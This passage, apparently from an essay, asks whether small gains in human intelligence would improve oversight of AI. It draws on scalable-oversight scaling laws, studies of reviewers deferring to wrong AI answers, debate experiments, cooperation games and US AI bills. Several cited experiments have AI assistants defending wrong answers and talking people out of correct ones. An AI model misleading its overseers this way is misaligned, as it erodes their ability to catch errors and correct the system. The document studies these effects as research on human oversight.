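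Whether even one in a thousand would do so depends on schools, scholarships, visas and security rules. The benefits of a larger pool and wider recruitment multiply. If poorer countries supply 100 overseers, a 40% larger pool might add 40, but if wider recruitment has first raised their number to 1,000, it might add 400. An employer who recruits only from a few American and British universities would get almost nothing from the larger pool.

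The specialist count also leaves out most of the people oversight relies on. An ordinary software engineer who reviews AI-written code is overseeing AI, and so is an auditor who checks an AI system's accounts. Specialists also need statisticians, security engineers, lawyers and the teachers who trained them. These professions employ far more people than AI safety does and draw on a broader range of ability. If everyone gained 3 IQ points, about 13,000 more people per million would score above 130, but only about 1,200 more would score above 145.

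These employers may also face a shortage of talent that the leading laboratories don't. An AI company can usually outbid a hospital for an engineer, so the hospital hires from whoever remains. If there were more able people to choose from, the hospital would have a better chance of finding someone who can tell when its diagnostic software is wrong.

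## How an overseer's ability affects the checking of AI work

A more capable engineer who checks a hospital's diagnostic software can still fail in two ways. The software may produce more reports than she has time to read, or she may read a wrong report carefully and still believe it. A small gain in ability hardly helps with the first problem, because AI output grows so fast. It helps more with the second, though mainly when she could almost spot the error already. Experiments on people who check AI answers suggest that a few IQ points matter less than having enough time and finding out afterwards which answers were wrong.

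### How much a reviewer can check

Suppose a gain in ability makes every reviewer 3% faster and no less careful, while the amount of AI work that needs review doubles every year. (The doubling rate is an assumption, not a measurement.) The reviewers lose their advantage once the work has also grown by 3%:

days until the gain has gone = 365 × log₂(1.03) ≈ 16

Growth in the work would offset a 10% gain in speed within 50 days. If the work doubled only every four years, it would offset the 3% gain in about two months. Like the faster pharmacist, these reviewers would still check more than they would have without the gain, but a shrinking share of the total.

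People also get worse at checking as they go on. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) tested whether people could judge if news texts were authentic and if a machine had written them. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, and participants increasingly called everything fake. A decline is plausible, but the figure of 30 is uncertain because 1,054 people made only 2,318 judgments in total, so few can have reached a thirtieth text.

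A reviewer with too much to read can cover more of it by spending less time on each item, but she then understands less of each one. The volume of work therefore makes each item harder to check.

### Whether the reviewer can tell right from wrong

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to scalable oversight, the name for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems reliably. They treat oversight as a contest that the overseer wins by, for example, picking the right answer. The chance of winning is:

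success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system succeeds half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the chance of success is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Nobody has established how many rating points correspond to one IQ point, so the table gives three scenarios for an overseer who starts 400 points behind. The last column assumes that leading systems gain 100 points a year.

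| Rating points the overseer gains | Remaining gap | Chance of success | Time until the system is 400 points ahead again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 400 | 9.1% | |
| 25 | 375 | 10.4% | 3 months |
| 100 | 300 | 15.1% | 1 year |
| 200 | 200 | 24.0% | 2 years |

The ratings in the formula measure skill at one oversight task, and a cleverer overseer does not always have more of that skill. Engels and colleagues propose that general ability matters only between a lower and an upper limit. Between those limits:

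task rating = lowest task rating + slope × (general rating − lower limit)

With a slope of 0.5, for example, 100 more points of general ability add 50 points to the task rating. The task rating stays at its minimum below the lower limit and at its maximum above the upper limit. Someone who has never heard of depreciation won't catch an AI system's mistake in calculating it, even if she becomes slightly more intelligent. A trainee accountant who half follows the calculation may benefit a lot. An experienced accountant who already catches every such mistake has no room to improve.

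Engels and colleagues checked this pattern with a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying between one and four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who stops on 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop between 17 and 20. The researchers had AI models write programs to play the game. The weakest models' programs played about equally badly, stronger models' programs played better, and extra ability stopped helping once a model had found the winning method.

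They then tested AI models as overseers in four more demanding contests. One was debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. On three of the four sets of debate questions, judges with more general ability did better, while more able debaters were no harder to judge. Enhancing the overseer would help in a task like that. In another contest, general ability helped the overseen systems a lot and the overseers hardly at all.

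Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, which ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% depending on the contest, with debate the highest. These estimates already account for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The rate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other contests, an overseer acting at random would almost never win, so even a 9.4% success rate took some skill.

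All the overseers were AI models, and nobody knows whether human overseers' results would follow the same curves. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so they partly measure how pleasant a model's answers are. The shape of the curves is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

### How well people check AI answers

The formula leaves out a human weakness, the readiness to believe a machine that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an AI model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants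 would have done better by accepting all of them.

Some of the checking worked. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of those, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model would probably contradict itself less.

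An earlier experiment, led by Samuel Bowman in 2022, was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for longer. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy improves on the model's score only while people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, and models answer more questions correctly each year.

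An AI can also talk people out of a correct answer they already have. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant instructed to defend a particular answer. The last question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always defended the wrong answer. For some students, the assistant had also been wrong on all four earlier questions. Of these students, 48% gave up their correct answer if they hadn't been told the answers to the earlier questions, compared with 21% if they had been shown the correct answer each time. Each group had only about 50 students, but two earlier experiments showed the same pattern.

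Debate gives the judge a reason to doubt each side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two copies of a strong AI model about a scientific or technological development that few people know well. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. A conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for one side made no significant difference (51% before, 49% after). Groups of judges using weighted voting did better still, rising from 46% to 65%.

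These gains are real but start from a low base. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, and 58% is only 8 points above chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and found a smaller gain. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

A more able judge doesn't necessarily benefit more from a debate. Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, including two that were right about 85% of the time before the debates. Afterward, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

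### Ability, time and feedback

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a few extra IQ points would affect a reviewer's performance. The study used questions whose obvious answer is wrong. The best-known question of this kind asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

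In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. Some worked alone, and others could consult an AI assistant that gave the right answer to a random half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People working alone answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with the assistant answered 71% correctly when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence by about 12 percentage points.

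More intelligent participants were better at resisting the assistant's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave gave everyone a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. When the assistant was wrong, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.96 times the odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). A gain of 3 IQ points is 0.2 standard deviations, so it should multiply the odds by 1.96^0.2, or about 1.14. That would raise accuracy from 31.5% to about 34.5%, with a range of 33% to 36% given the uncertainty in the estimate.

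In the success formula, odds 1.14 times as high correspond to about 23 rating points, so the 25-point scenario may be roughly what a modest enhancement programme could achieve. On the same basis, 30 IQ points would correspond to about 230 rating points, a little over two years of the assumed progress in AI. These are rough guesses, because they assume that intelligence caused the difference and apply a result about trick questions to professional review. Extending the result to 30 IQ points also goes well beyond the evidence. However, a two-minute test measures intelligence imprecisely, which would make the effect of intelligence look smaller than it is.

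In the second experiment, with 485 people, intelligence test scores did not predict whether participants accepted the assistant's answers, but trust in AI did. When Shaw and Nave pooled the data from all 1,372 participants, intelligence again gave some protection, but trust in AI had a considerably larger effect in the opposite direction.

Changing the conditions of work made more difference than 3 IQ points would:

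| Change | Effect on accuracy when the AI assistant is wrong (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 more IQ points (calculated above) | +3 |
| A limit of 30 seconds per question | −11 |
| A small payment for each correct answer, and feedback after each question | +15 |

Part of the time limit's effect comes from the scoring, because Shaw and Nave counted unfinished questions as wrong. Still, a manager who rushes reviewers could easily undo the benefit of better nutrition. In the third experiment, payment and feedback multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.78. Based on the estimate from the first experiment, it would take about 30 more IQ points to have the same effect.

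Feedback probably contributed more to this than money did. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no measurable effect in the study by Recchia and colleagues, whereas feedback alone made a large difference to the students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Real reviewers seldom get immediate feedback, because if someone could already tell them which AI answers were wrong, the review would be unnecessary.

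Making people think before they consult an AI has had mixed results. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 398 people looked for flaws in written passages, and some had to work on the passage themselves before they could open a chatbot. Thinking first did not help people find more flaws, and every group found and correctly classified only 38% to 45% of them. But once they had found a flaw, people who had to think first classified it correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those who could use the chatbot freely. People who only had to wait just as long did so 84% of the time, so part of the benefit may have come from the pause.

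### What reviewers know

An overseer's knowledge of the subject matters as well as their general ability. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant could talk people out of a correct answer about 82% of the time when they were 50% sure of it, but about 60% of the time when they were 90% sure. Confidence is only a stand-in for knowledge, but the difference is large.

Other studies also link relevant knowledge to better judgement of AI output. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were more familiar with fake news were better at judging whether a person or a machine had written a text (correlation 0.35). *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that experts taking a test with an AI assistant used it mainly to check their own answers, and were more likely than non-experts to recognise and ignore its false statements.

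Tests of reasoning have predicted accuracy somewhat less well. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, accuracy correlated at 0.25 with skill at arithmetic and statistics and at 0.15 with skill at formal logic. It had no clear relationship with scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people look past a tempting answer. Each participant answered only four questions, so luck will have weakened these correlations. But even if the true correlation with numerical skill were twice as high, numerical skill would explain only a quarter of the variation in accuracy between people.

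An overseer's willingness to think may matter as well as ability. Jones and colleagues found that AI assistants were less likely to persuade people who enjoy effortful thinking. The persuasion rate fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that enjoyment. Nutrition and schooling programmes don't obviously change this trait.

These studies used different tasks and measures, so they can't show whether knowledge, time or general ability matters most. But they give employers a reason to choose reviewers who know the subject over slightly cleverer ones who don't. Greater general ability could still help indirectly, by letting people learn a subject faster.

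### When the expert makes the mistake

Even experts can be a poor standard for checking the strongest systems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and other physicists much longer. The team gave each problem to five AI systems with internet access and compared their final answers with the specialists'.

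OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. The team had at first marked several more of its answers as wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct in each of those cases.

Marking in physics has also gone wrong on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 230 expert-written, graduate-level questions. An audit of 98 rejected questions traced 86 to faults in the test, 4 to grading mistakes and only 8 to the AI model. In another set of 50 expert-written questions, 30 contained errors.

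A more able physicist would presumably make fewer such errors, so enhancement could help here. But *TheoPhysEval* also shows why experts may not need to match the system. The specialists couldn't produce a flawless solution the first time, yet they recognised the correct one when the disagreement made them look again. Disagreement can't help when the expert and the system make the same mistake, or when no expert has solved the problem independently. At a day each, 50 independent solutions would take one person about ten working weeks, while the AI did the same work for $116.

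No one person could have written all 50 solutions. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and a specialist might struggle to solve even all the problems in one branch of physics. A few more IQ points would not turn an expert on fluids into an expert on black holes. An employer that wanted to check work across all of physics would need many specialists.

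The mistakes that remain also become harder to see as systems improve. Two of the weaker systems used formulas for five dimensions on a problem that had four, which an expert would notice at once. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one case it used starting values from a relevant published paper instead of the ones the question specified. Catching this error takes more patience than brilliance, because the reviewer has to compare the solution with the question line by line.

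All of these problems have a single correct answer. Chandra and colleagues think that AI systems are still poor at choosing worthwhile questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, though they base this on experience, not measurement. People overseeing a research programme may therefore still make some decisions better than the system, even if they can no longer keep up with its calculations.

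### Near the threshold and far from it

Whether a small gain in ability is worthwhile depends on how far the overseer is behind the AI. The table shows the success formula's results for a 25-point rating gain from three starting positions.

| Points by which the system is ahead | Success before the gain | Success after the gain | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 53.6% | 3.6 |
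| 400 | 9.1% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| 800 | 0.99% | 1.14% | 0.15 |

People who expect enhancement to help can reply that AI work varies so widely in difficulty that some of it will always be near the limit of what a given reviewer can check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The share of errors they caught rose gradually with the size of the error, from 29% for errors of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. If reviewers in general find small errors harder but not impossible to see, a slight gain in ability should let them catch a few more errors of every size. A company that reviews a million pieces of code a year would then catch many more errors in total, even if no individual reviewer noticed the improvement.

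The reply is convincing for ordinary work, such as hospital software or business accounts, where a competent person could find many of the errors. It is weaker for the most advanced systems. If such a system is 800 points ahead at some task, even a 230-point gain, which strong amplification might provide, would raise an overseer's chance of success only from about 1% to 3.6%. In calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval*, the best systems may already be far ahead of most of the people who would check their work.

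In many organisations, something other than the reviewer's ability limits oversight. Even a clever auditor will miss what is in a system's logs if she cannot see them, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on approving releases quickly has little reason to look for faults. Chan and colleagues warn that faster AI progress could also make people careless by leaving less time for each decision. One of their proposed measures is for companies to look back at how well their oversight worked. That would give reviewers some of the feedback that helped so much in the experiments, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort of the measures of oversight they recommend to companies.

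## Whether more able populations make better public decisions

An auditor can search an AI system's logs only if the company or the law lets her see them. Voters, legislators and officials decide what the law requires, so enhancement might improve oversight by improving their decisions, even if reviewers got no better at their job. More able voters might choose better policies, more able officials might write and enforce better rules, and people might find it easier to make agreements and keep them. The clearest evidence is for this last effect, cooperation, and comes from laboratory research. In the United States, where Congress has passed none of the three serious AI bills its members have proposed, conflicting interests and a lack of staff seem to be bigger obstacles than a lack of intelligence.

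### Countries with higher test scores

Countries whose pupils do well on tests tend to be richer and better governed. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2012) compared economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with scores on mathematics and science tests from 1964 to 2003, converted to a common scale. Where scores were one standard deviation higher, income per person grew 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points faster each year. If the effect were proportional, a gain of 3 IQ points (0.2 standard deviations) would add 0.24 to 0.4 percentage points a year, leaving a country 10% to 17% richer after forty years than it would otherwise have been.

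Good institutions could have produced both the growth and the scores. When Hanushek and Woessmann controlled for openness to trade and security of property, the estimated effect of scores fell from about 2.0 to about 1.25. The original estimate may have included growth that institutions caused. Or skilled populations may build good institutions, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real benefit of skills. Hanushek and Woessmann favour the second explanation and treat 1.25 as a lower bound, but the figures fit either one.

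The original comparison also has a timing problem, because pupils take decades to become a large part of the workforce. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) compared the same test scores with growth from 1995 to 2014. The scores explained 11% of the differences in growth between countries, down from 57% in the original comparison. In a similar check, Hanushek and Woessmann had found that tests taken before 1985 predicted growth from 1980 to 2000 even better, but they had suitable data for only 25 countries. Breton found that higher scores raised growth only in countries with little schooling, and not in those that averaged more than 7.5 years of schooling in 1985. If so, higher scores would not raise growth in most of the countries that build advanced AI.

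Hanushek and Woessmann themselves call it "virtually impossible to identify causality in a thoroughly convincing manner" from so few countries.

*Human Capital and National Institutional Quality* (Jones and Potrafke, 2014) found that countries with higher average IQ estimates scored better on an index of property rights, even after adjusting for income, region, legal system and years of schooling. In a preliminary 2013 version, an average IQ 10 points higher was associated with an index score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. On that basis, 3 IQ points would correspond to about 0.13 points on the index's scale of 1 to 10. The index comes from an affiliate of Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group. It rates corruption, political stability, how easily people can register property, and protection of intellectual property, but not whether governments check AI systems.

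The IQ estimates are a much worse problem. Many come from a database begun by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who called himself a "scientific racist", according to Science Focus' *'It's rigged'*. He based Somalia's average on a single study of children in a refugee camp. For many other countries, the early versions of the database had no test results and used figures from neighbouring countries. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, told Retraction Watch in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the database has no scientific merit. Her campaign has led journals to retract two papers that used it.

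Jones and Potrafke's results hardly changed when they raised every score from sub-Saharan Africa to at least 76, and then to at least 80. This doesn't make the data reliable, since a minimum removes the least believable scores without supplying the true ones. In a more useful check, they repeated the analysis with scores derived from PISA and another international school test, and found effects of similar size.

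School test results come from better samples, but governments run most schools. A competent government can train teachers, pay them on time and stop officials from stealing the textbook budget, and its pupils will do better on tests as a result. *Institutional Quality Mediates the Effect of Human Capital on Economic Performance*, a 2014 World Bank paper, models effective government as one of the causes of educational results. Peace and good health could also improve both government and test scores. We therefore can't use comparisons between countries to work out how much better a government would become if its people gained 3 IQ points.

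In the 2013 draft, the scores of a country's top 5% predicted its institutions somewhat better than the scores of its bottom 5%, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.48. Jones and Potrafke take this as evidence against the idea that the least able citizens hold institutions back. The difference would matter if the link between scores and institutions were causal, but it is small, and the two sets of scores are strongly correlated across countries.

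### What voters do with more ability

School reforms allow a fairer comparison here too. *Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (Milligan, Moretti and Oreopoulos, 2004) used changes in compulsory schooling laws in the United States and the United Kingdom. Extra schooling made Americans more likely to vote, but not people in the United Kingdom. The difference may be partly because Americans usually had to register themselves, which takes some initiative. In both countries, people with more schooling took more interest in politics.

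Voting more often doesn't mean voting well, and it is hard to measure how well people vote without taking sides. John Marshall (2016), in *Education and Voting Conservative*, studied the 1947 British reform that raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15. Each additional year of late secondary school made people 12 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative later in life, apparently because it raised their incomes. Readers will disagree about whether that was an improvement. If schooling changes votes by making people richer, it changes what they want from a government but may not improve their judgement of how well it governs.

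More able voters may also be no less biased. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students many reasoning problems and compared their answers with their university entrance scores. Higher scorers did better on some problems, such as judging whether a conclusion follows logically when it sounds false. But they were just as prone to many well-known errors, including spending more on something because they had already paid for it and rating arguments higher when they agreed with the conclusion. Students vary less in ability than the public does, so a wider sample might show a stronger link between ability and avoiding these errors. Even so, people can be good at reasoning and seldom apply it to their own opinions.

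In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. Some of the tables were about a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many participants who saw this table concluded that the cream works because 223 is the largest number, but only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users.

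When the table was about rashes, people who were good with numbers interpreted it correctly more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, with crime rising or falling. In this version, numerate people tended to do the calculation only when the obvious answer went against their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most about what the table showed.

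This famous finding may not be reliable. In *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues again found that people misread figures that contradicted their politics, but found no good evidence that numerate people were more prone to this. It is safer to conclude that ability doesn't cure partisan reasoning than that it makes partisan reasoning worse.

More able voters would improve AI law only if they voted partly on AI, recognised which proposals would work, and had a candidate who offered one. Ability mainly affects the second condition. Suppose two candidates both promise independent safety tests, but one would let AI companies choose their own testers. A slightly more able voter is slightly more likely to notice this flaw if she reads both plans. But she has little reason to read them, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the election.

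American voters already seem to want stricter AI rules, without any cognitive enhancement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll by the newsletter Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. That preference may or may not be wise, and it is too general to give legislators much help in choosing between testing regimes.

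### Politicians, officials and forecasters

Elected politicians are already abler than average, at least in Sweden. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) combined the ability tests Swedish men took for military service with records of everyone who stood for office. Politicians scored well above the people they represented. They also tended to outscore their brothers, so the result does not simply reflect well-off families getting their sons into politics. Politicians' parents also had much the same range of incomes and occupations as other people's parents.

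The study suggests that democracies can find able leaders in their existing populations, though other countries may select less well. It doesn't show that cleverer politicians pass better laws. A general gain of 3 IQ points might raise candidates' ability by about as much, a small addition to the advantage they already have. Able politicians could still use their intelligence mainly to win elections.

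Officials who regulate AI also have to guess what systems will be able to do by the time a rule takes effect. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) studied this kind of skill in 743 volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years about 199 events in world politics, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. More intelligent volunteers were more accurate, and so were those who knew more about politics, kept an open mind, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts often.

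In an experimental part of the study, the organisers also assigned some volunteers to training or to teams, and both helped. Welton Chang and colleagues found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training in probability made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, and the advantage appeared in each of four years. The training taught people, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened and then consider what was special about the case.

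An agency could give that training to its whole staff in one afternoon. The training could help less with questions about AI, which may be harder to forecast than elections because there are fewer similar cases to start from. More able officials would probably learn the method faster and apply it better, so enhancement would add to the benefit of training.

More able officials would improve AI governance only if ability is what their agencies lack. An official who correctly forecasts that a company's next model will be dangerous can do little if she has no power to delay its release, or if her minister prefers the company's optimistic forecast.

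### Keeping an agreement

Many dangers from AI are problems of cooperation. Two companies might both prefer that each test its models for three months before release, but each would gain customers by releasing early while the other waits. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports an experiment on whether more intelligent people handle such situations better.

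The researchers gave students a reasoning test and invited them back two days later, with higher scorers and lower scorers in separate sessions. They did not tell the students how they had divided them. Students then played many repeated games in pairs, with a new partner for each game. In every round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect, and earned points that the researchers exchanged for money:

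| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | You get 48, partner gets 48 | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
| You defect | You get 50, partner gets 12 | You get 25, partner gets 25 |

After each round there was a 75% chance that the game would continue, so on average three more rounds followed. A player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 2 points in that round. If the partner responded by defecting from then on, the first player lost 23 points in every later round, or 69 in expectation.

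Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Then the higher scorers learned to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to a specific mistake. Lower scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, taking the 2 points but ending an arrangement that was working. The researchers compare this to people who can state a rule correctly but forget to follow it.

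Niceness alone does not explain why the higher scorers cooperated more. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, they cooperated about as rarely as the lower scorers, except in one session where cooperation rose sharply. They also had little advantage in two games where players were not tempted to break a working arrangement. In one, each player preferred a different outcome, and both got nothing unless they agreed. Players usually solved this by taking turns. Higher scorers worked this out a little faster, but the two groups earned almost the same.

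Across all versions of the experiment, 792 students took part. Some versions grouped students by personality. More agreeable students cooperated more at first, but the difference faded with experience. More conscientious students cooperated less, mainly because they were too cautious to risk getting 12 points. Of the three traits, only intelligence had a large, lasting positive effect on cooperation.

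A modest enhancement programme would change cooperation far less than the gap between the sessions suggests. If one group came from the top half of a bell curve and the other from the bottom half, their averages would be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, or 24 IQ points on the general scale. A gain of 3 points is an eighth of that, so it would raise cooperation by about 6 percentage points if the effect is proportional.

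Even that may be too much, because sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers did not differ significantly from those with only higher scorers. Cooperation was about 14% lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones. The higher scorers seem to have taught the others, for instance by reliably punishing defection. Real populations and parliaments are already mixed, so they may have most of this benefit now.

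The results of the mixed sessions also depended on players not knowing how intelligent their partners were. In a later experiment, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players this information, and cooperation fell. More intelligent players trusted a partner less when they knew the partner had scored lower. Strong amplification could cause a similar problem, because it would give a few people a very large advantage that others would probably know about. A programme that gave everyone a few points would not create such a visible divide.

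Better cooperation would help with AI only if both parties expected many more dealings with each other, could see whether the other kept its word, and gained from the agreement. The experiment met these conditions, and players saw every move. AI companies, by contrast, can hide how much they test. A company that expects the next model to decide the race is in something like the 50% game, or worse, and cleverer players did no better in that game. Inspections that revealed broken promises might therefore increase cooperation more than a few extra IQ points would.

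### The AI bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues count three serious American bills on the most advanced AI systems. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What else distinguishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
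| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government staff inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended harm that models do to others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the oversight gap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small American testing body, require a set level of human oversight and limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

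Legislators evidently understand enough to write such bills, and they learned quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in the American debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, seven weeks passed between the first discussion draft of a broad AI law and the introduction of the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Legislators had new information and a strong reason to pay attention to it, but they had not become more intelligent.

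Agreement has been harder. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that overriding those laws would make it do more harm than good. The original FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with the Democrat Lori Trahan, has not formally joined it. Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three current bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican.

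Campaigners and companies also disagree about who should write the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for binding rules set by the government instead of AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further. A company that wants to avoid fifty different sets of rules can fully understand this letter and still oppose it.

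Many bills have also stalled before a vote. As of mid-September, none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three more AI bills in the Senate had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Party leaders decide which bills get time. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could quickly change the prospects of all these proposals, although any still pending then will have to start again.

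More intelligence might help the two sides find a compromise. In another game that Proto and colleagues tried, players could settle on a fair outcome that each was tempted to abandon, and those who scored higher on the intelligence test did so more often. But the players all wanted as many points as possible, and they knew from the rules exactly what each outcome was worth. Legislators disagree about how dangerous AI is, how much power Washington should have and whom they answer to, and an extra 3 IQ points would not settle those disagreements.

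A law would still need people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Because there are only about five leading laboratories, the institute thinks the government could do the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. It also notes that the proposal it reviewed states companies' liability for severe harm only as a general principle, which somebody still has to turn into a workable legal standard.

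Ability matters more at this stage. Drafting a liability rule for AI is difficult, and a good tester may spot a danger that an average one misses. A larger supply of able people would make such staff easier to find, but CAISI would still need the money to hire them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, and argue that institutions need serious reform to keep doing their job. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, and ask how regulators could make trials faster while keeping them safe. The same approach suits AI oversight. If a testing agency needs nine months to hire an engineer and six more to get her a security clearance, raising applicants' ability would not remove either delay.

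Supporters of enhancement can fairly reply that someone has to design the reforms, and that more able people would probably design them better. But Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions during the current transition, so the designers will mostly be people who are already adults.

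## When the gains would arrive, and what a halt in AI development would change

If a new programme gives iodine to a woman who conceives in December 2026, her child will turn 25 in September 2052, and no employer can benefit from the child's extra ability much before then. Several forecasters expect AI systems to do nearly all AI research by about 2032, when the child will be at most five. Advocates of genetic enhancement know about this mismatch. Some want governments to halt AI development for decades, and others bet that AI will take longer than most forecasters think.

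### From decision to effect

A stimulant works within about ninety minutes on someone who already oversees AI. The course that improved volunteers' forecasts took less than an hour, though an auditor who wants to learn statistics properly might need two years of evening study. Giving 15-year-olds an extra year of school would take about ten years to affect 25-year-olds. Iodine in pregnancy, lead removal and embryo selection would all take about 25 years, because the children have to grow up.

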